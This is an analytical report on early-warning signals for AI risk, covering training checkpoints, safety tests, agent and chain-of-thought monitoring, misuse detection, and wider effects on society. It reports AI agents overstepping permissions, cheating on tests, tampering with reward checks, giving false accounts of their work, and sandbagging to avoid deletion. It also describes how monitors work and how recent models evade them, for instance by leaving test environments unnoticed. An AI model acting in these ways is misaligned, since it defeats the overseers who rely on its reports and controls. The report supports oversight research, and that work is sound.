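Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and can test each one. METR's template ties these tests to growth in effective compute, and AISI thinks a more sophisticated approach would test at intervals throughout a model's lifecycle. The usual aim is to catch unexpected capabilities before training ends. If a checkpoint suddenly does much better at hacking exercises, the developer can tighten security before continuing to train the model.

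A second reason, that an unfinished model can do harm, became at least as important in 2026. During reinforcement learning, an agent practises tasks with real software, and it may reach systems outside the training environment if the developer has isolated that environment badly. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes risks as "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself".

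OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. During the pause, it improved isolation, network controls and monitoring, and strengthened its alignment training (training a model to behave as its developer intends) and the related thresholds. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs for longer, and restarted one of them on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

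An engineer can also watch how a model earns its rewards. Suppose a model practises repairing faulty programs and gets a reward whenever the program passes a set of checks. It could earn the reward by repairing the program or by rewriting the checks. If an engineer reads 200 successful attempts every week, and the number in which the model tampered with the checks rises from 2 to 5 to 11, the model is learning to cheat. This is about the best time to find the problem, because the developer can correct the reward before the habit spreads to other tasks. Only the developer's own staff can see these attempts, so an outsider has to rely on the company's account of them.

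### Tests before release

Before release, testers measure three properties of a model. Capability tests check whether it can do something dangerous, alignment tests check whether it tends to misbehave, and safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to make it break its rules. A model can get a good result on one kind of test and a bad result on another, so a single "safety score" would be hard to act on.

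In 2025, Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a broad set of such tests on 18 models available by 10 July. Thirteen were open-weight and five were proprietary, and they came from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. No model crossed a red line, but results in several areas fell in the yellow zone.

| Risk area | What the tests covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
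| Cyber offence | Getting into servers to find a hidden string; turning a security flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Finding errors in laboratory procedures; knowledge of hazards, and refusal to share it | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models in the yellow zone |
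| Strategic deception | Lying under pressure; hiding ability during a test | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to pursue the developer's aim while pursuing another | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Setting up a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most models green, certain reasoning models yellow |
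| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone assigned |

The exceptions in the table, "certain reasoning models" in the yellow zone, were probably a better guide to future models than the majority. Only eight of the 18 models could reason at length before answering, so the exceptions made up a larger share of the reasoning models than of the whole set. This newer kind of model has since become standard at the frontier.

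The result for biology and chemistry is a weaker warning. Liu and colleagues could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone, and they wanted a more detailed study of how an attacker would use a model before claiming more. They assigned no zone to collusion because it depends on how several agents interact, which testers can't infer from one model's ability.

Zones also hide gradual change. Liu and colleagues found that the safety scores of newly released models were slowly getting worse in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion. Cyber offence stayed in the green zone every time, so a developer who checked only the zone would have missed the movement towards the line that a plot of the scores would have shown.

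In version 1.5, from February 2026, Liu and colleagues used more complex scenarios for cyber offence and tested how well newly released models persuade each other. For uncontrolled research, they studied agents that get worse as they add to their own memory and tools. This is sensible because such an agent can pass every test on its release day and go wrong a month later. They also tested ways of reducing the risks.

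The July 2025 green result for cyber offence was soon out of date for frontier models. On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in a coming model. The company expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Four weeks later it released the model, GPT-6 Astra, the first it has rated critical for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rating means that the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The Shanghai laboratory and OpenAI use different thresholds, so their results aren't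 strictly comparable, but the green result would still have been a poor reason to feel safe fourteen months later.

Results on conduct are worse than those on safeguards. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI checked five frontier models for cheating in a series of cyber tests. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. AISI counted the cases with an automated monitor, which it revised several times to reduce false alarms and then checked against examples that people had found by hand. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats the counts as minimums. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert.

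Safeguards have improved by comparison. A universal jailbreak is a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find one had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, although every system was still vulnerable. Hours of expert effort are a good indicator because they approximate the effort an attacker would need. They offer no reassurance about open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards.

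### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but the Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that the company had dropped the release. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in carrying out tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly in alignment tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, identifies two evaluations in which it did worse than its predecessor. One tested whether the model stays within what its user has authorised, and the other tested whether it truthfully reports what it did during a task.

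An agent that exceeds its permissions and gives a false account of what it did is worse than one with either fault alone. If the agent reports that it exceeded its permissions, its owner can undo the damage and tighten the permissions, but a false account leaves the owner with no reason to look. A company that lets an agent work overnight depends on the agent's report in the morning, and the more work the agent does without help, the less of it anyone sees directly.

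OpenAI had most of the parts of an early-warning system: indicators in the two evaluations, a company standard that served as the alarm level, and people with the authority to stop the release. The warning came before any customer had the model. Heeding it was bad for business, since the news broke the day before the company's annual developer event and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models.

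Much less is public about the size of the problem. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives no scores, pass mark or number of test tasks, all of which affect how much the result means. If the older model oversteps its permissions in 2 per cent of tasks and the new one in 4 per cent, the expected counts in a test with 200 tasks are four and eight. Chance could easily produce that gap between two equally good models. With 2,000 tasks, the expected counts are 40 and 80, and chance would almost never produce a gap that large. An outsider who doesn't know the number of tasks can't tell a strong warning from a cautious reaction to a weak one.

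Jackson doubts that OpenAI withheld the model as a publicity stunt, because investors had been reacting badly to news about safety problems. Jackson still expects some people to suspect one, since a model too dangerous to sell sounds powerful. Jackson objects to OpenAI making the decision at all. The company had a strong financial reason to release its best model and decided, apparently alone, that it was not good enough. A competitor with the same test results might have decided otherwise. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release. This is a good argument for outside review even if OpenAI chose correctly, because the next decision may go the other way and the public would have no scores to check.

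Jackson reports that OpenAI intends to build further versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it works on the faults. That suggests the company blames the later stages of training, since a fault from pretraining would probably carry over to the new versions. If so, testing checkpoints during reinforcement learning could have given the warning earlier, when correcting the faults would have been less disruptive than cancelling the release.

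The decision also covered only public release, but an agent can overstep its permissions inside the company too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start using it, along with monitoring of everything the model does inside the company. For a developer whose strongest models work in-house for weeks or months before release, an alarm on internal use is arguably more important than one on public release.

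### Why a test can miss a danger

Some behaviour is too rare for a test to catch. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a test with 100 tasks has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing it. A tester would need about 3,000 tasks for a 95 per cent chance. Once the model carries out a million tasks a day, the same behaviour occurs about 1,000 times daily. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers as short of time and computing power, so they often cannot run thirty times as many tasks.

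Testers can also easily miss an ability that a model has. Liu and colleagues ran general capability tests alongside their risk tests, including on Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b, which can answer with or without reasoning at length first. With the same weights, it solved 23 of 30 problems from a mathematics competition with reasoning on and ten with it off. On a set of practical tasks for agents, it solved 26 per cent with reasoning and 34 per cent without. A tester who tried only one setting would have underestimated the model on one of the two tests, and a thief or a patient hobbyist can try many more settings.

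The third difficulty is that the model may recognise that it is being tested. *Testing can't keep up with rapidly advancing AI systems* quotes the International AI Safety Report 2026, which states that it has become "more common for models to distinguish between test settings and real-world deployment". A model that can tell the difference may behave better than usual during a test, or hide an ability by answering badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

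IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 case in which OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research gave the model o3 a chemistry test, along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself.

The note matters in weighing this case because it gave the model a reason to fail. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI's December 2025 trends report likewise found that models could underperform when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. TC260 later warned about such behaviour without establishing how often models do it on their own. Even so, testers can no longer assume that a low score means low ability.

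Test recognition is especially troublesome for an early-warning system because it can make the measured rate of misbehaviour fall when the actual rate has not. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 per cent of real tasks and of tests it doesn't recognise, but in only 0.5 per cent of tests it does recognise. If it recognises 80 per cent of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2 per cent. Now suppose its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95 per cent of the tests. The measured rate falls to about 0.7 per cent, and the developer announces an improvement even though the model still misbehaves in 4 per cent of customers' tasks.

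Testers can reduce this error by making tests more realistic, comparing test results with the model's behaviour in ordinary use, and examining cases where the model seems to take the test for reality. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, which could make the result less worrying. Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, still found the result concerning because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets that it had stated were real.

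### Monitoring agents at work

Monitoring can in principle cover all of a model's behaviour, whereas tests only sample it. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Good monitoring should detect when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues a strategy that nobody approved.

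People can't review everything a busy agent does, so the usual monitor is another AI model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier agent checks another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them. Ordinary security software watches the network at the same time. If the monitor finds something suspicious, it can block the action or alert a person.

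The monitor has to be fast because an agent that takes a step every five seconds takes 720 steps in an hour. An hourly review would help investigators reconstruct an accident but would seldom prevent one. For the same reason, monitoring has spread from products on the market to work inside laboratories. OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra's internal tasks from start to finish, including the model's chain of thought. AISI added live monitoring to its own tests after agents in a cyber evaluation acted against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

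An agent's reasoning can reveal its purpose when its actions don't. The agent that was moving customer records got past a permission check with a password from an old file. When it opened the file, a monitor that saw only the action log couldn't have told whether it was looking for customer records or for a way around the check. If the agent had written "I need credentials with more access", a monitor that also read its reasoning could have stopped it one step earlier. The lead time is only a few seconds, but that is enough for software to refuse a request.

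The people who run an agent often see less of its reasoning than its developer does. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared what the main providers offered in May 2026. Anthropic could return a model's reasoning in full or as a summary, but several of its models left it out by default. OpenAI gave customers summaries and a count of the hidden tokens, and Google displayed the thinking process in its console. A hospital that monitors a rented agent, or a regulator, may therefore have to work from a summary that another model wrote or from the agent's actions alone.

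### How far written reasoning can be trusted

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called the ability to read a model's reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". They recommended combining this kind of monitoring with other methods, because it misses some misbehaviour, and asked developers to consider how their training decisions might make the reasoning harder to read.

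The evidence was fairly reassuring for a while. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that frontier models had little ability to change their written reasoning when instructed to. A model that can't keep something out of its reasoning when asked would presumably also struggle to keep a plan out of it.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. The first improves as perplexity falls and with some changes to a model's architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase the second. Wang and colleagues expect these abilities to make more intelligent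 models harder to monitor, but they call both imperfect measures of the problem. They are right to be careful, because a model that can leave something out of its reasoning when asked may never do so in ordinary work.

AISI reached a similar conclusion from its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated. Recent models solve harder problems without visible reasoning and can better control their reasoning text when told to. In simulations where researchers told models to leave a weakly protected environment, recent models more often left without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions.

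The study's conditions were deliberately difficult. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that one of the leading models refused most attempts, even though AISI tested a version with its protections switched off. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. The study doesn't measure how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use, which is the figure an operator would most like to have.

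Better behaviour doesn't necessarily make a model easier to monitor. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that in OpenAI's own evaluations the model was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions, while its reasoning had become harder to monitor. The improved behaviour is not a strong reason to monitor the model less, because the evidence for it comes partly from the same monitors and from tests that the model may recognise.

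The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an additional stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less readable, and monitoring improved in all three. The method needs no monitor during training, which matters because a model rewarded for satisfying a monitor may learn to do so without behaving any better. However, the test covered only three models, all damaged on purpose, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Developers might also hesitate to add the stage if it made their products slower or less capable.

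Developers could start by regularly measuring how readable a model's reasoning is, and treat that as a warning indicator. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) divides the monitoring of reasoning into a sequence of five conditions, each with its own indicator. One condition is that the monitor actually catches harm. If several indicators worsen at once, an engineer should begin with the earliest condition that failed, because that is where monitoring first broke down. A developer could set a warning threshold, or yellow line, for each indicator and switch to stronger isolation or human approval when a new model crosses it.

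A model's reasoning is only one of five sources of evidence that AISI examined in May 2026, using 25 expert interviews. The others are the model's behaviour, the activity inside its network, its memory, and training that makes it more honest about itself. AISI expects several of these sources to degrade. According to its summary of the work, it therefore recommends trying to preserve the existing techniques and investing in newer ones as a fallback.

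### What Framework 3.0 asks of people who run agents

The longest of the three appendices to TC260's Framework 3.0 is a risk management framework for agentic AI. In it, TC260 asks the people responsible for agents to manage agent risks separately, in addition to following the general rules for AI systems. The main text of Framework 3.0 groups these risks under permissions, planning, tools and memory, and a monitoring plan needs a different record for each.

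For permissions, the operator needs to know which accounts an agent used and whether its task required them. A useful indicator is how many times a week the agent asks for access it has never needed before. For planning, a reviewer has to compare the agent's steps with the original request to catch errors such as "cancel Thursday" turning into cancelling every Thursday. For tools, the record should include each tool's reply as well as the agent's request, since an attacker may control the reply. For memory, the operator needs a dated list of every change and its source. If a supplier's bank details change, a clerk can then see that the new number came from an email, and can phone the supplier to check it.

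TC260 also warns that unexpected behaviour by autonomous models makes it harder for people to control them, interrupt them, and trust the results of safety tests. Interruption is the easiest of these to measure. For example, an operator could order a working agent to stop at a random moment each month and record the time until its last action ends. If the time rises from two seconds to forty, or the agent finishes its task instead of stopping, the operator has found a serious fault before an emergency.

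Principle 1.3 of the Framework calls for clear safety responsibilities for model developers, service providers and users, and its fifth chapter has separate guidelines for developing, deploying, operating and using AI. This division fits the stages of monitoring quite well, because a developer can test how readily a model oversteps its permissions, but only the company running the agent knows, for example, that its accounts department never needs the payroll password. If the developer and that company are different firms, their contract should specify who reads the logs at night.

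### Signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Who can measure it, and when | Inherent risk it can reveal | Known blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from computing power and loss | Developer, before and during each large run | Dangerous abilities in the next model; reasoning that will be harder to read | Gains from new methods and later training; bad conduct |
| Checkpoint tests and samples of rewarded work | Developer, at intervals during training | Sudden jumps in ability; learning to cheat | Rare behaviour; outsiders see none of it |
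| Capability tests | Developer and government institutes, before release | Skill at cyberattack, weapons knowledge, self-replication | Abilities that testers fail to draw out or that the model hides |
| Alignment tests | Developer and government institutes, before internal use and before release | Exceeding permissions, cheating, false reports | Models that recognise the test; rare behaviour |
| Hours needed to find a jailbreak | Expert testers, for each new model | Weak safeguards | Methods that nobody tried; altered copies of open-weight models |
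| Log of an agent's actions | Developer or operator, continuously | Unauthorised access, altered memory, failure to stop | The purpose of an action that looks harmless |
| Written reasoning | Developer continuously; customers often only in summary | Plans to break a rule, before the agent acts | Reasoning that the model doesn't write down or leaves out |
| Activity inside the network | Whoever holds the weights, in tests or in use | Possible signs of deception that the text doesn't show | Techniques are new, and their limits poorly understood |

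## Monitoring use and effects on society

A model that passes every test before release can still write letters for a fraudster. The company that runs the model usually has the first evidence of this because it stores the conversations. Evidence of secondary risks comes from data on payrolls, university admissions, electricity use and public opinion, which tends to arrive later and is harder to connect with AI.

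### How a provider finds misuse

Suppose a gang opens 40 accounts with a chatbot provider and uses the model to write affectionate messages to lonely people, then requests for money a few weeks later. Staff can't read every conversation, so software screens them first. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash matching among the company's tools. A classifier is a model that sorts text into categories, such as fraud and ordinary business. Hash matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

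Hash matching is reliable only for material that somebody has already catalogued. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports about the sexual abuse and exploitation of children to NCMEC, the US clearing house for such reports. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), about 84 per cent came from hash matching and 13 per cent from a classifier for new images. The gang's messages are all new, so the provider needs a classifier to catch them, but each message on its own looks like a love letter.

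The provider therefore has to look at whole accounts. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes hierarchical summarisation, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. One message asking a romantic partner for help with a hospital bill is unremarkable, but thirty such messages to thirty different partners in a week would stand out.

Investigators can also link accounts that share a payment card, a device or an odd turn of phrase. Suppose the classifier flags 1 per cent of ordinary messages and 2 per cent of the gang's. An account that sends 50 messages will produce one flag on average if it belongs to the gang and half a flag if it doesn't, which is too small a difference to act on. The gang's 40 accounts together send 2,000 messages and produce about 40 flags, compared with about 20 for 2,000 ordinary messages. Fewer than one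 in 10,000 groups of ordinary accounts sending that many messages would produce 40 flags by chance. But the provider has to be sure that the accounts belong together. Everyone at a university may share an internet address, so a provider that links accounts by address could mistake a class on fraud prevention for a gang.

Because misuse is rare, many flagged groups will be innocent, so a person has to check them. A reviewer might find, for example, that a suspected gang is a bank's training department. At OpenAI, trained reviewers read the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the account's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, find a breach of the rules or pass it on for closer investigation.

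If the user is a gang, the company closes the account, looks for the gang's other accounts and tries to stop it from opening new ones. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, about one in ten. The share of all bans that were wrongful is probably lower, because people who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, but it can't be calculated from these figures. The number of bans is also a poor indicator of misuse, because it includes people who connected from countries Anthropic doesn't serve and rises whenever detection improves.

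Banning a gang that runs romance scams doesn't help the people it has already deceived, and the gang can move to another chatbot. So the provider also has to tell others, such as the dating site, rival AI companies or the police. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including a network of fake dating apps. Anthropic shared intelligence about these operations with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

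### A warning that stopped at the company

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for activity related to gun violence. After a person reviewed the account, the company closed it but did not tell the police. Eight months later, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning" in the conversations. The killer had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the killer's name became public. O'Leary added that the company would report the first account under its newer, more flexible criteria.

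Eight months is a long lead time. The detector and the human review both worked, but the threshold for calling the police was too high. This is easier to see in hindsight. Outsiders don't know how many similar accounts the reviewers saw that month whose owners never hurt anyone, and a lower threshold would have meant reporting some of those people to the police too.

From July to September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other authorities. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new level of referrals is better than the old one. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but hasn't committed to including these figures.

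### The Russian and Iranian campaigns

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. Both groups connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

The Russians used ChatGPT mostly for office work. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they had it write reports to unnamed superiors about what they were doing in Latin America. They appeared to control a research organisation there, the Social Research Center, through an invented leader called Mia Clark. Its employees apparently did not know who they worked for. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of the centre's published work was original research by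 these employees.

In the reports, the Russians also described impersonating an education authority in Peru and asking schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet covered one such event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded publicly. In Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny the claim, as Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

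The Iranian group invented seven journalists. It used ChatGPT to polish long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The campaign had been publishing for about fifteen months when OpenAI announced the bans, although the company may already have been watching the accounts for a while.

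OpenAI lacked some information that an official would want. It did not know who read the Russian operators' reports or who was paying the Iranian operators, whose activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client. Most of the Russian campaign's material did not come from ChatGPT, so OpenAI had to reconstruct the campaign from the group's own reports and news coverage. Those reports were unreliable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's caution that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and such exaggeration can mislead investigators as well as the operators' superiors.

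OpenAI also couldn't see whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind. It rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian articles 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, on which few campaigns score above 2. But the scale measures how far a campaign spreads, for example whether politicians react to it, and a politician can react to a story that convinced nobody. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) likewise treats the influence of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

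The provider was lucky that the Russians used AI as a shortcut. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this had helped get them caught. A more careful group would have written its own memos. The Iranians' requests must have looked much like those of any freelance journalist whose first language isn't English, except that the articles appeared under seven names.

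Usage records are still a good place to start an investigation. In an August 2026 case, OpenAI began with AI-written social media posts and found a Russian-linked website full of copied academic work, with a "sovereignty" index favorable to Russia. Usage records are a poor measure of a campaign's size, because its operators may do most of their work outside the service that keeps the records.

### Open-weight models

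A gang that runs an open-weight model on its own computer avoids this kind of monitoring, because no provider can see its messages or close its account. If the gang rents the same model from a cloud company, the company could screen the conversations much as OpenAI does, though it may have promised its customers not to.

Malicious users can also split their work across models from different providers, so that each provider sees at most part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and malware, and asked it how to automate more of the work through DeepSeek, a Chinese developer's model. A Russian campaign used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed to be for other companies' video models.

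Better monitoring of hosted models may push misuse onto downloaded models, where providers can't see it. Suppose 100 gangs use AI for fraud, 80 of them through hosted services. When the providers improve their detection, 40 gangs switch to downloaded models. The providers' count of active gangs falls by half, although all 100 are still using AI for fraud. A regulator who relied only on the providers' figures would wrongly conclude that this kind of fraud was declining.

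To catch this, the regulator also needs data on victims, such as fraud reports from banks. These arrive after somebody has lost money, but they cover fraud committed with any model. If the providers' figures fall while the banks' figures rise, gangs have probably moved to models that the providers' figures don't cover.

### Incident databases and the press

An incident database collects cases from many companies and countries. The public AI Incident Database relies on published reports. For example, it includes the text of O'Leary's letter, which describes the account that OpenAI flagged in June 2025. But O'Leary wrote the letter after the shooting, so the database could not have provided a warning in Tumbler Ridge. If the account's owner had never hurt anybody, the flag would probably not have appeared in the database.

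Events that reach the press are more likely to get into an AI incident database, so changes in press coverage can make accidents appear to rise when they are falling. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 minor accidents in one year and newspapers report 2 per cent of them, so the database gains 20 entries. The next year there are 500 accidents, but newspapers report 6 per cent because AI is in the news. The database gains 30 entries, a 50 per cent increase, even though accidents halved.

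Geography has a similar effect. The United States accounts for 40 per cent of the cases that Jia and colleagues collected, which may reflect where reporters and researchers work as much as where AI goes wrong. Companies' own threat reports have another bias. Anthropic, for example, chose the cases in its September 2026 report because they were notable and novel.

The databases are still useful for finding out whether something has ever happened. A hospital that plans to buy a dosing chatbot can look up how others have failed and test for the same faults. To learn how often these chatbots fail, somebody would have to pick a group of hospitals in advance and have them record every error for several months, including routine ones.

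### Privacy and censorship

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and fantasies they would never act on. Many would be appalled to learn that a stranger had read these conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT conversations, some with sensitive personal details, to improve OpenAI's models. This purpose differs from catching criminals, but users can't tell who is reading their conversations or why.

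A report to the police can also do great harm if it is wrong or incomplete. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer whom police accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. OpenAI had passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a good deal, for instance if they showed that he was writing a story with ChatGPT's help.

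Censorship is another concern, because a company that can detect fraud in private conversations can use the same tools to detect criticism of the government. This concern is realistic in China, where providers already have to control their models' political output.

Part of the privacy problem has a technical solution. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, an Anthropic tool meant to remove personal details from conversations and then group the conversations by topic. An analyst can see a cluster with a title such as "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails" and track its growth without knowing whose conversations it contains. That is enough for an indicator, but to stop a particular person, someone has to go back to the account.

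Monitoring can also protect the people whom censors persecute. The misuse that Anthropic found in 2026 included surveillance systems for identifying and tracking dissidents. If the company had not monitored how customers used Claude, it would have kept helping to build these systems.

Courts may discourage companies from checking users' conversations for danger. By September 2026, victims' families, survivors and the government of British Columbia had filed 38 lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge. In 정 (2026), *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, the South Korean lawyer Jeong Ho-seon points out that a company that searches for dangerous conversations may bear more responsibility than one that never looks, because a court can treat it as being in control of the risk. Yet under South Korean law, a company that voluntarily gives a user's conversations to the police may face a privacy dispute over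 whether the threat to life was urgent enough. Jeong advises companies to settle in advance who decides and by what criteria, and to keep a record that nobody can alter.

The privacy objection is a good argument against secret criteria. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic made two police referrals within six weeks without a published threshold for either. A company could publish its general test, the number of referrals and how they turned out, while keeping the details of its classifiers private so that criminals can't evade them. The objection is weaker against screening itself. Screening gave OpenAI its only chance to prevent the Tumbler Ridge murders, though the company didn't take it.

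### Jobs and what students choose to study

Companies attributed 208,000 layoffs in the United States to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to a Goldman Sachs count reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The bank also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

The layoff and construction figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. The layoff figure is a running total over three and a half years, and some of those people have since found other work. The construction figure is the number of extra jobs at one time. The construction jobs also may not suit the people who were laid off, since a copywriter in Boston is unlikely to take construction work in Texas.

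The layoff figure depends on the reasons companies choose to give. An executive who hired too many people in a boom may prefer to blame AI, because it sounds modern and investors like it. Another may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. The figure is available within weeks of an announcement, but it leaves out the junior jobs that firms never advertise, so it would miss AI's main effect if that effect is on hiring.

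Junior vacancies would be a better indicator. A statistician could compare firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that adopted it later, which would remove much of the effect of interest rates and recessions because these hit both groups. If junior vacancies fall by 12 per cent at the early adopters and by 8 per cent at the others, the difference of 4 percentage points is a rough estimate of AI's effect. The estimate could be wrong if the early adopters were already in trouble and bought AI to save money. The comparison also stops working when the answer matters most, once nearly every firm has adopted AI.

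Students have already reacted. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026. Over two years, enrolment has fallen by 18 per cent in undergraduate programmes and 27 per cent in graduate programmes. The undergraduate fall in the first year must have been around 7 per cent, so the decline is speeding up. Total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so a general shortage of students does not explain the fall.

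Press coverage attributes the fall in enrolment to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs. That is plausible, but enrolment reflects what eighteen-year-olds and their parents believe about the job market, and those beliefs may come from the same coverage. Graduate programmes depend heavily on foreign students, so changes in visa policy could explain part of their larger fall. The figures also came out only at the end of October, months after most students had chosen a course and probably longer after the first graduates had failed to find work.

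Enrolment is therefore a late and indirect measure of lost jobs, but it gives much earlier warning of a possible shortage of programmers. Employers can already see that fewer will be graduating in 2030, when they may turn out to need them after all.

### Electricity

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030 under governments' stated policies, and attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Use would grow by about 16 per cent a year. The extra 515 terawatt-hours are roughly what 59 one-gigawatt nuclear reactors would produce if they ran continuously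 for a year.

Grid operators need to know what will happen in their own region, so a global total for electricity consumption doesn't help them much. Annual consumption figures are also available only after the electricity has been used, while applications for grid connections are often made years beforehand.

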